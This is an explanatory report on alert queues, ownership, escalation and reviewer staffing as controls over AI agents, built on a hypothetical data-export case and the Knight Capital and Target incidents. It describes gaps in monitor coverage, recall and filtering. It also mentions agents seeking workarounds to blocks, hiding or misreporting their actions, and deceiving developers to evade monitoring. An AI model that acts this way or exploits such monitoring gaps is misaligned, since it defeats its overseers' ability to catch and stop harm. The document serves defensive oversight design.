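# Alert ownership, escalation and the authority to intervene as controls over AI agents

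## When does a queue of alerts count as a control over an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions through tools, accounts and files over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and maintain computer systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. Because the loop lets an agent try one approach, fail and try another without human input, the agent can also do a fair amount of damage before anybody checks its work.

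Organisations run monitors over their agents. A monitor is a rule, a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) or another AI model that checks what an agent does and raises an alert when some activity seems to need a decision. The alerts go into a queue, which has rules for ordering them and assigning them to people. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each run some version of this on their internal coding agents.

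A control is a measure that reduces a stated risk and that someone can test to see whether it works. A queue of alerts is not a control on its own, because an alert is only a record and the agent carries on until a person or a program stops it. Whether the queue reduces any risk depends on what happens after the monitor raises an alert.

### From the flag to closure

In a hypothetical case, a monitor flags a maintenance agent at 02:10. The agent has access to a company's production database, which runs its live services, and is exporting a table of customer records to an address outside the company. Nothing else is certain yet. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a file the agent read, or the agent may have misunderstood its task. An engineer may also have asked for the export because the address belongs to a supplier that is taking over the data.

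An alert may have an innocent explanation. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor at Google that has reviewed a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged did not stem from adversarial intent, and often the agent had misread the request or pursued the user's goal too eagerly. But a leak of customer records harms those customers just as much when the agent meant no harm.

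Software or people first triage the alert, sorting it by severity and by how likely it is to be true. The alert also needs an alert owner, the person answerable for bringing it to a decision. If the owner lacks the expertise or the power to decide, escalation passes the alert to someone who has more of either. Somebody along this path must hold intervention authority, the standing right to suspend, restrict or change an agent without first seeking permission. That person can order containment, which stops the agent from causing further effects, whether or not anyone yet knows the cause. At 02:10, containment might mean revoking the agent's database credentials.

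The next question is reversibility, meaning whether the company can undo the effects, by when and at what cost. A customer table sent to an outside address is hard to fully undo, since nobody can verify that every copy is gone. The last step is closure, which means ending the alert with a record of the finding, the action taken and a check that the action worked. If a reviewer marks the 02:10 alert "resolved" and nobody checks that the transfer has stopped, the alert has left the queue without reaching closure.

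*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework that divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people must distinguish real problems from noise. Intervention requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or override the system. A company can do a lot of monitoring with almost no ability to intervene, so a busy alert queue doesn't show that anyone can stop the agent.

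### Review before the action and review after it

A reviewer can look at an agent's action while it is on hold or after it has begun. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation puts the action on hold. The software registers a pending decision, notifies a person or some other higher authority, and suspends the agent until an answer arrives, so the customer table stays where it is at 02:10. If the review comes afterwards, the agent acts, the monitor checks the record, and the reviewer learns of the export when it is already under way or finished.

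The difference is clearest when nobody answers an alert. Some work is left undone if the action waits for an answer, but otherwise the agent carries on and the company bears the consequences of whatever it does next. Designers can inadvertently create the same problem in an approval system by setting a time limit after which the software treats an unanswered request as approved.

Checking an agent's actions before they run delays its work, which explains much of the preference for checking them afterwards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews actions after they happen, though a faster version could eventually check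 them beforehand. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory that mixes the two approaches, monitoring most internal agent activity without delaying it and reserving blocking classifiers for the most autonomous uses.

Shah and Flynn think that for low-risk, reversible actions, it is enough to read transcripts after a delay and repair any damage quickly. For particularly high-risk actions, they want the system to block the action before it happens. An export of customer records to an unknown address is hard to reverse, so their rule seems to require approval first. But the export will be held for approval only if somebody foresaw that a maintenance agent might attempt it and wrote a rule to stop it. Otherwise, the company learns of the export through an alert.

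### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors classify controls by when they act on the harm. A preventive control stops the event from happening, a detective control discovers it, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. In the 02:10 case, a network rule that refuses connections from the database to unfamiliar addresses would be preventive. The monitor's alert is detective. Revoking the agent's credentials and pressing the recipient to delete the file are corrective. A queue for reviewing actions after they happen is therefore a detective control, and it is also corrective only if the reviewer can act. If the system holds each action until the reviewer responds, the queue becomes preventive.

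GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for managers in US federal agencies, emphasizes preventive controls. That priority clearly makes sense for data leaks. Some people go further and argue that companies should constrain agents through sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and limits on their capabilities instead of monitoring them. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) reply that relying on constraints alone assumes companies can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. That seems right, but it is a reason to use both, not to rely on a reviewer to react in time to a data export that the company could have foreseen.

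Alerts also need follow-up when a preventive control has blocked the action. Pistillo and colleagues point out that monitors that can block generally block individual actions, and that agents can and do keep looking for workarounds at machine speed. If the network rule had blocked the export at 02:10, the agent would still have had its database access at 02:11, and somebody would have had to decide whether it should keep that access.

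### Good design and actual operation

A control is well designed if it would reduce the risk, provided that everyone followed it and the equipment worked. It operates effectively if both of those conditions were met over the period in question. US auditors have long treated design and operation separately, and a 2004 auditing standard in the files of the SEC, the securities regulator, puts the testing of each under its own heading. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, also told auditors to check whether the person performing a control has "the necessary authority and qualifications to perform the control effectively", in a paragraph that took effect in 2006 and has since changed.

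The wording comes from financial audit, where the concern is a false figure in the accounts, but it fits an alert queue fairly well. A night reviewer who sees the export but is not allowed to intervene lacks the authority, while one who is allowed to suspend the agent but cannot read a database log lacks the qualifications.

A queue can operate perfectly and still be badly designed. Suppose the company promises to review every alert within four hours and always does, but the customer table takes ten minutes to copy. The queue would pass an audit that checked only its operation, even though the company could lose the table every time before anyone reviewed the alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, warns of another design fault, in which the named owner of a decision cannot stop, revise or narrow the action. It advises organisations to assign that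 authority before they assign accountability.

The opposite failure, a well-designed control that isn't running, is harder to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against weapons-related misuse in May 2025, but that until April 2026 those classifiers did not protect the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The case involved people talking to a model, not agents at work, but the same failure can occur with agents. With no records reaching reviewers, an empty queue looked the same as it would have if there had been no misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes preventive controls for a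 related weakness, meant to keep other safeguards switched on by stopping employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

### The control as a chain of probabilities

For a queue to stop a harmful act, several things must all go right, and one can write them as a product of conditional probabilities. Start from a harmful event that an agent has begun, and ask how likely it is that the queue leads somebody to stop it in time:

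P(stopped in time) = P(monitored) × P(flagged | monitored) × P(kept | flagged) × P(reviewed in time | kept) × P(judged correctly | reviewed in time) × P(reviewer may act | judged correctly) × P(stop works | reviewer may act)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is conditional on every earlier link having worked. The values below are illustrative and do not describe a real organisation.

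| Link | In the 02:10 case | Illustrative probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | A monitor covers the agent's database session | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flagged | The monitor raises an alert on the export | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Kept | No later filter discards the alert as noise | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Reviewed in time | A person opens the alert while a stop would still help | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Judged correctly | That person recognises a real leak | 0.90 | 0.37 |
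| May act | That person has the right to suspend the agent | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Stop works | Revoking the credentials ends the transfer | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The chain stops only about 28% of harmful events in time, even though six of the seven values are 0.8 or higher and most managers would be content with any of those six.

Coverage, the first factor, is the share of harmful activity that a monitor sees, which can differ a good deal from the share of traffic it sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of traffic as falling outside its monitoring. However, OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If harmful activity is concentrated in the unmonitored traffic, a traffic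 figure of 99.9% is a poor guide to coverage.

The second factor is the monitor's recall, the share of harmful events in monitored activity that raise an alert. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. With recall of 0.52 instead of 0.8, the chain would stop only about 18% of events. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some others. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure recall, because the comparison leaves out events that both the employees and the monitor missed.

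Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is not a separate factor in the formula, but it matters because false alerts use up reviewers' time and companies install filters to save that time. Pistillo and colleagues combine two Anthropic disclosures, which suggest that monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. Most of the rest are presumably harmless, but a process that removes 1,999 of every 2,000 flags could easily remove a true one. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges occasionally updating its filters without evaluating the effect on recall.

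Whether a review is timely depends on how fast the harm unfolds as well as how fast people work. Pistillo and colleagues count three delays: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. A reviewer also needs enough knowledge to reach the right conclusion. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents handle new clients, the reviewer must decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. A security analyst at 02:10 can see that data is leaving without knowing whether a move to a new supplier is in progress.

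There is almost no public evidence on how well the human links perform. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of human reviewers comparable to the tests companies have run on their monitors. The 0.9 for correct judgement in the table is a guess and may be too high.

### Where an improvement pays

Because the factors multiply, increasing any one of them by a given percentage increases the result by the same percentage. Raising recall from 0.8 to 0.95, which would be difficult engineering work, lifts the result from about 28% to about 33%. Raising timely review from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts it to about 42%. Even perfect recall would lift it to only 35% if nothing else changed. If timely review stayed at 0.6, the result could not exceed 60% even if the other six factors were perfect.

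Slow review may not be the weak link in every company. A company with reviewers awake all night and a monitor that catches three in ten harmful events should spend its money on the monitor. Cost matters too, and the number of reviewers needed to get from 0.6 to 0.9 has to be calculated separately. But the monitor's catch rate alone isn't enough to judge the queue. To stop 90% of harmful events with seven equally good links, each link would have to hold about 98.5% of the time.

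Because the formula has conditions, measuring each link separately as an average over all alerts and multiplying the results can mislead. The chain concerns true alerts, which may be handled quite differently from the average. Good triage puts them at the front of the queue, so people reach them sooner than most. A large incident delays them, because its alerts arrive together and wait for the same few reviewers. Links may also fail together. An export disguised well enough to slip past most monitors will probably puzzle the reviewer as well. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring several links at once by planting deliberate flaws in agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people.

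The product leaves out some benefits, including deterrence. The formula starts from a harmful event that has already begun, so it does not count events that never begin because an employee directing an agent knows that somebody is watching. It is less clear whether monitoring also deters agents themselves, and an agent might only hide its conduct more carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators to examine whether knowledge of monitoring changes behaviour, which seems wiser than assuming an answer.

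Late reviews are also useful, although the formula counts them as failures. A person who reads the 02:10 alert at nine in the morning cannot get the table back, but can withdraw the agent's access to the other tables and add the missing network rule. Shah and Flynn report that Google's delayed review of coding tasks helped its engineers build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, which lets them respond in real time to problems such as unintended deletion of data.

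The formula also treats harm as all or nothing, but stopping the agent partway may prevent some of the harm. If the export runs at a steady rate for twenty minutes and somebody stops it after five, three quarters of the customer records never leave. The benefit depends on what the records contain. If each one exposes only the customer it describes, the company has to warn roughly a quarter as many people. If the first row held an administrator's password, stopping the rest of the export does little to reduce the harm.

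## Who owns an alert, and how does it reach someone who can decide?

When an alert is raised at 02:10, "the owner" can mean at least four different people. The agent's business owner is the manager who wants the agent's work done and answers for its cost and results, perhaps the head of data operations. The monitor's owner runs the software that raised the alert and answers for its misses and false alarms. The alert owner has to get a decision on this particular alert that night. The decision-maker has the authority to act on it, for example by revoking the agent's access to the customer database.

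One engineer in a small company may hold all four roles, and that can work well enough. Problems arise when a company fills one role and assumes it has filled the others. Listing the head of data operations as the maintenance agent's "owner" in the company's inventory does not put anybody on duty at 02:10. Alerts can also end up with the engineers who built the monitor, because they set up the mailbox. Those engineers can tell whether the monitor has malfunctioned, but probably not whether a new supplier is due to receive the customer table.

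### Warnings that nobody had to answer

The stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software fault on 1 August 2012, after its systems had sent emails about the fault for an hour and a half. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had put new code on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function, so Power Peg would now keep sending orders to the market after the customer's order was full.

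Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, a group of Knight employees received 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not review them when they arrived. After the open, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to exchanges, resulting in more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

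According to the SEC, either a procedure that fed the emails into Knight's monitoring or a second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. The emails might not have been enough, because anyone who opened one would still have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm retired it, and guess that the message was related to the new code. Nobody on the distribution list was responsible for finding out what the emails meant.

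After the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for serious incidents, so its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Nobody had been responsible for acting on the emails, and it seems that nobody was in charge of deciding what to do after the open either. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

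### From a team to a named person

A company repeats Knight's arrangement when it sends alerts to a shared mailbox or assigns them to "security". The remedy is a rota that names one person for every hour, and software that pages that person by phone. The person on duty acknowledges the alert to confirm that they have it and are working on it. If they don't acknowledge it within a set time, the software automatically reassigns it to a named deputy. The deputy should be someone who is unlikely to be unavailable for the same reason, since two analysts on the same shift may both be busy with the same outage.

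When an alert is handed over, the outgoing owner should keep it until the next owner accepts it by name, with a note of what is still open. Otherwise a shift change can leave the alert without an owner.

Reassignment can also leave an alert with two owners. The analyst who slept through the first page may wake half an hour later, open it, and restore the access that the deputy has just revoked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a remedy for the same problem among software workers. Each time a job is reassigned, its new owner gets a new number, and the system that the job acts on rejects any change carrying an old number. An alert system could likewise refuse commands from people who no longer own the alert. It should probably refuse only commands that restart the agent or restore its access, since a late command to stop an agent does much less harm.

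An acknowledgement shows the company that someone has the alert, but that person may still do nothing about it. Something like this may have happened at the US retailer Target in late 2013, when thieves stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), draws on press coverage and outside experts' analyses and hedges its main findings with phrases such as "appears to have failed".

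According to that report, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. On 30 November the attackers installed a program for moving stolen data out of the company, and a second security product, FireEye, raised urgent alerts about the same server. FireEye raised more alerts when the attackers updated the program around midnight on 2 December, the day data began to leave. Target's security team had not allowed FireEye to delete the malware automatically, so a person had to respond, and the team did not react to the alerts. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach when the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December, twelve days after the first FireEye alert.

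It is not clear what the security team thought of the alerts. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) quotes the finance chief, John Mulligan, telling the committee that the company was asking hard questions about "the judgments that were made at that time". His wording suggests that people looked at some of the warnings and decided not to act, but he may have meant other decisions. The alerts carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff accept that Target's employees could have taken them for false positives if the system often raised alarms.

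Two rules would have made that mistake harder to make. First, an owner who decides to do nothing must record the decision and the reason, so that somebody else can question it. Second, repeated alerts must go to a more senior person, even if each one looks like noise by itself. Under that rule, the alerts that two separate products raised about the same server within about three days would have been escalated.

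### Which team should answer first?

A company can send alerts about an agent to the team that runs the agent, to security operations, or to a separate safety team.

The agent's team knows the most about what it should be doing. Its engineers might recognise the supplier's address at 02:10 and settle the matter in a minute. But they also have reasons to find the alert harmless. They may have written the instruction that went wrong, they have deadlines that depend on the agent, and stopping it makes work for them. Knight's experience is less direct evidence of the same problem. The people who understood the router best spent the 45 minutes trying to repair it, and may have been too absorbed to consider disconnecting it.

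Security operations usually has people on shift overnight who know how to cut off access quickly and whose performance does not depend on the agent's output. But they know less about the agent, and their training inclines them to look for an attacker. That can mislead them, since most of the events Google's prototype monitor flagged involved no adversarial intent. An analyst who finds no intruder may close the alert while the agent is still deleting files.

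A safety team knows how AI models misbehave, including how a model might misreport its own work. It is independent of the agent's team, but it is likely to be small and work office hours, and it may know as little as security does about the supplier. It also has an interest in finding dangerous behaviour, since that is its purpose, so it may read too much into an ordinary mistake.

For most companies, it is probably best to send urgent alerts to security operations and treat the agent's team as a source of information. The analyst can ask that team whether anyone ordered the export, but the engineer who answers should not be able to close the alert. Less urgent alerts can go to the agent's team, as long as the safety team rereads a sample of the alerts the agent's team closes. Alerts suggesting that an agent hid or misreported its actions should reach the safety team however urgent they are.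 This is a judgement about incentives and working hours, and a company whose agents run only in the daytime under close supervision could reasonably choose differently.

### An escalation ladder

An escalation ladder sets out in advance who gets an alert, how long they have to respond, and who gets it next. The ladder is based on the alert's severity, which should depend on how bad the effects could be, how fast they are spreading and how hard they are to undo. The agent's apparent intent is a poor basis for severity because nobody knows the agent's intent when the alert arrives.

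The times below are illustrative and are measured from the alert. A company would have to calculate its own based on how fast the harm happens and how many reviewers it can pay.

| Severity | Typical agent activity | Alert owner | Acknowledge within | Decide within | Next rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm under way that is hard to undo, such as customer data leaving the company | Security analyst on duty | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | Deputy analyst, then duty incident manager, then automatic suspension |
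| High | Serious harm possible within hours, such as an agent granting itself new access | Security analyst on duty | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Duty incident manager |
| Medium | A broken rule with effects that the company can undo, such as deleting files that have a backup | Engineer on duty in the agent's team | 4 hours | 1 working day | Manager of the agent's team, with a copy to the safety team |
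| Low | Unusual activity with no apparent harm | Agent's team | 1 working day | 5 working days | Weekly review led by the safety team |

In the 02:10 case, the triage software rates the alert critical because customer records are going to an unfamiliar address. It pages the security analyst on duty, whose phone is on silent. At 02:13 the software reassigns the alert to the deputy, who acknowledges it at 02:15. The deputy can see the data leaving but knows nothing about a new supplier. The deputy calls the engineer on duty in the agent's team, who does not pick up. At 02:18 the deputy revokes the agent's database credentials.

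Assuming, as before, that the export runs at a steady rate for twenty minutes, 40% of the records have gone by then. If the first analyst had acknowledged the page at 02:12 and also taken three minutes to act, 25% would have gone. If the deputy had slept through the page too, the incident manager would have received it at 02:16. If the manager had also failed to respond within three minutes, the software would have suspended the agent at 02:19, with 45% of the records gone. The automatic suspension matters because an escalation that ends with another person can still go unanswered. If each person had been allowed half an hour to respond, the whole table would have been exported before the deputy was paged.

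The deputy acted without knowing whether the export was legitimate. If the supplier turns out to be genuine, the company has to restart the export and apologise to a data engineer, which is minor compared with the possible leak. For a critical alert, the escalation ladder should therefore not require proof of wrongdoing before the deputy can act. It is harder to decide whether a deputy should have that power over every agent, since stopping some agents also does damage.

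Time limits set when an alert must be escalated, but the deputy should also be free to escalate on their own judgement. An analyst who has acknowledged an alert but cannot make sense of it should be able to wake the incident manager at once, without waiting for the ten minutes to pass. Managers can discourage this without meaning to, for instance by complaining about a call that turned out to be a false alarm.

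The alert stays open after the credentials are gone. At six in the morning a day analyst accepts it by name, along with a list of the remaining tasks: finding out who asked for the export, asking the recipient to delete the records, and getting a decision on whether the company must tell anyone outside. The incident manager and the company's lawyers should make that decision, not the analyst.

### Alerts between a vendor and its customer

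The escalation ladder is harder to set up when the company rents the agent. Suppose a vendor hosts the maintenance agent and runs the monitor, while the customer owns the database. The vendor's analyst sees the alert and can suspend the agent's session, but doesn't know whether the export is legitimate. The customer can tell whether it is and can revoke the database credentials, but hasn't seen the alert. Each company may reasonably assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

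Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. If one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system alone. When several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them can do so. Open environments such as the public internet have no central authority. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that interact with other agents, but the same problem arises when a customer rents an agent to work on its database, because neither the provider nor the customer can carry out every step alone.

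The two companies therefore need to agree on the escalation ladder in their contract. Each should name a contact who answers at night, and the contract should state which company owns an alert until the other acknowledges it. It should also let the vendor suspend the agent if the customer doesn't answer a critical alert in time. Some customers will object, because a vendor that can stop an agent on its own judgement can also interrupt their business by mistake. Those customers could limit the vendor's power to suspend the agent to a few kinds of activity, such as bulk exports to new addresses.

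The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's rules for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, as they stood in May 2026. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider (the company that supplies the system), and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

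If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidance, explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. This is similar to how paging software reassigns an alert when nobody responds in time. But an export that takes twenty minutes would finish long before the 24 hours ran out, so the legal rule can't replace a contract that covers containment.

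### Reporting outside the organisation

Some escalation paths end with a public authority. The main AI laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents cover different companies and take effect at different times.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, to the provider first and then the authorities | Immediately after identifying a serious incident | 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
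| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, with the difficulty explained below |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (the most heavily trained general-purpose models), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
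| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's deadlines in the table are outer limits. The European Commission's *Article 73* (text as of 27 July 2026) requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Revoking an agent's credentials probably does not count as altering the system, but rewriting the agent's instructions to see whether the problem goes away might break the rule.

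The EU law postponing these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before their original start date of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III, which include Article 26 and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

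The amendment does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so providers have formally had to report serious incidents since August 2026. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Authorities probably cannot enforce the duty before then. It may not apply to some systems even after that, because the European Union exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

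Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The amendment does not change when this duty starts. California's SB 53 also concerns model developers. Its definition of a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if that happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. At a developer covered by SB 53, both a lawyer and an engineer may therefore need to review an alert about an agent that hid its actions.

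Article 73's outer limits run from when a company becomes aware of the incident, and the state laws' deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. If an alert goes unread, the date of awareness is open to dispute. Had such a 15-day rule applied to Target, the deadline would have been 15 December if counted from the first FireEye alert, or 27 December if counted from the Department of Justice's call. A company could claim the later date, which would give it a reason to leave alerts unread, and a regulator could reply that a warning delivered to the security team was enough. Recording when each alert arrived and who acknowledged it would at least settle the facts.

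The laws in the table may not cover the 02:10 export. A database maintenance agent is probably not a high-risk system, and the company that uses it is probably not a frontier developer. But if the records describe people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation normally gives the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the leak to notify the data protection authority. The incident manager's contact list therefore needs a number that reaches the company's privacy lawyer, including at weekends.

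## How quickly must an alert be answered, and how many reviewers does that take?

In the escalation ladder, an analyst had ten minutes to decide on a critical alert, but that figure was only an example. A company can calculate its own by adding up the time each part of the response takes and comparing the total with how quickly the harm happens.

### Where the time goes

Response time runs from the start of the harmful action until it stops, and it has five stages. Detection lasts until the monitor raises an alert, and waiting lasts until somebody opens it. Investigation is the time that person needs to find out what the agent is doing. Decision is the time taken to choose a response, including any phone calls to someone with more authority. Containment is the time the response takes to work.

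In the 02:10 case, detection was immediate. After a five-minute wait, the deputy took three more minutes to investigate, decide and revoke the credentials. With a slower monitor, the same response would have come too late. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to IT Brief Australia. A monitor that works this way might not report a twenty-minute export until the whole table had been copied.

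Google DeepMind (2026) measures its monitoring by time-to-response as well as by coverage and recall. A single figure for response time can show that a company is slow, but the company needs to time each stage of the response to know what to fix. In the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, detection and waiting together took about 18 minutes, but the run then continued for two and a half hours, so more reviewers would probably have made little difference.

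### From the harm to the deadline

The five parts together must take less time than the harm takes to become serious. The company has to decide what counts as serious. Suppose it decides that it must not lose more than half of the customer table. If the whole table would be lost at a steady rate over twenty minutes, the company has ten minutes to stop the loss. If detection takes two minutes, investigation and decision together take four, and revoking the credentials takes one, three minutes are left for waiting. The company should page the deputy well before those three minutes are up, or accept that it will lose more than half the table if a page is missed.

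An agent that files invoices under the wrong heading might take a week to do serious damage, so a reply the next day would be soon enough. A single response-time target for both alerts would be too slow for the export or needlessly strict for the invoices.

Some harm happens too fast for any response deadline to prevent. An agent with the right permissions can delete a table in seconds, before a person could read the alert. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the action's "reversibility window", the time in which somebody can still undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, Besanson regards review as structurally too slow, and the company must add reviewers, escalate earlier or block that kind of action.

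Average response times are a poor guide to whether a team meets its deadlines. Suppose one team answers each of ten alerts in 14 minutes, while another answers nine in two minutes and the tenth in 122 minutes. Both average 14 minutes. If the harm becomes serious after twenty minutes, the first team is on time for every alert and the second is late for one. If it becomes serious after ten minutes, the first team is late for all ten and the second is still late for only one. A better measure is the percentage of alerts answered on time, calculated separately for each level of severity so that a late critical alert isn't obscured by hundreds of minor ones closed quickly.

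Averages can also leave out alerts that nobody answered, since those have no response time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of all alerts on which nobody reached a decision.

### A million runs a day

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish, and ten of those runs are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 80%, so it flags eight of the ten. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 harmless runs. Reviewers receive about 1,008 alerts a day, of which eight are true, a precision of 0.8%.

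If each alert takes ten minutes, the day's alerts take 168 hours of work. That is 21 eight-hour shifts, assuming no breaks, meetings or difficult cases that take longer than usual.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% across 999,990 harmless runs produces about 1,000 false alarms, while the ten harmful runs can produce at most ten true alerts. Overlooking this difference between the numbers of harmless and harmful runs is called the base-rate fallacy. The 2026 survey credits Axelsson with the formal argument that even a highly accurate detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare, and describes this problem as still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

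Accuracy, the share of runs that the monitor classifies correctly, is especially misleading here. The monitor in the example misclassifies 1,002 runs in a million, so it is 99.9% accurate, but a monitor that never raised an alert would misclassify only ten and be 99.999% accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar warning and advises operators to treat the size of the human queue as part of the monitor's settings. That means the company should set the monitor's sensitivity and the number of reviewers together.

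The false-positive rate determines almost all of the reviewers' workload. Perfect recall would add only two alerts a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 and save more than ten shifts. The number of harmful runs, which no company knows exactly, hardly affects staffing. A hundred harmful runs instead of ten would increase the reviewers' work from 168 hours to 180.

The load also changes as the company uses its agents more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, calculates review load as the number of items multiplied by the time each takes, and allows for growth in both. If the number of alerts doubles in a year and each takes 10% longer because the agents' tasks have become more complicated, the load grows by 120%. A company that began with 25% more capacity than it needed would use up the excess in three to four months.

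### Why alerts wait even when there are enough reviewers

Alerts do not arrive at even intervals, so they can wait a long time even if the reviewers could clear them all by the end of the day. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has one reviewer. If λ is the average number of alerts that arrive in an hour and μ is the average number that the reviewer can clear in an hour, the mean wait before the reviewer opens an alert is

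mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ), where ρ = λ / μ

The ratio ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a reviewer clears six alerts an hour on average and five arrive, the reviewer is busy 83% of the time and the mean wait is 0.83 ÷ 1 hours, or 50 minutes. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the mean wait is 0.95 ÷ 0.3 hours, or about 3.2 hours. A 14% increase in alerts almost quadruples the wait. At six or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

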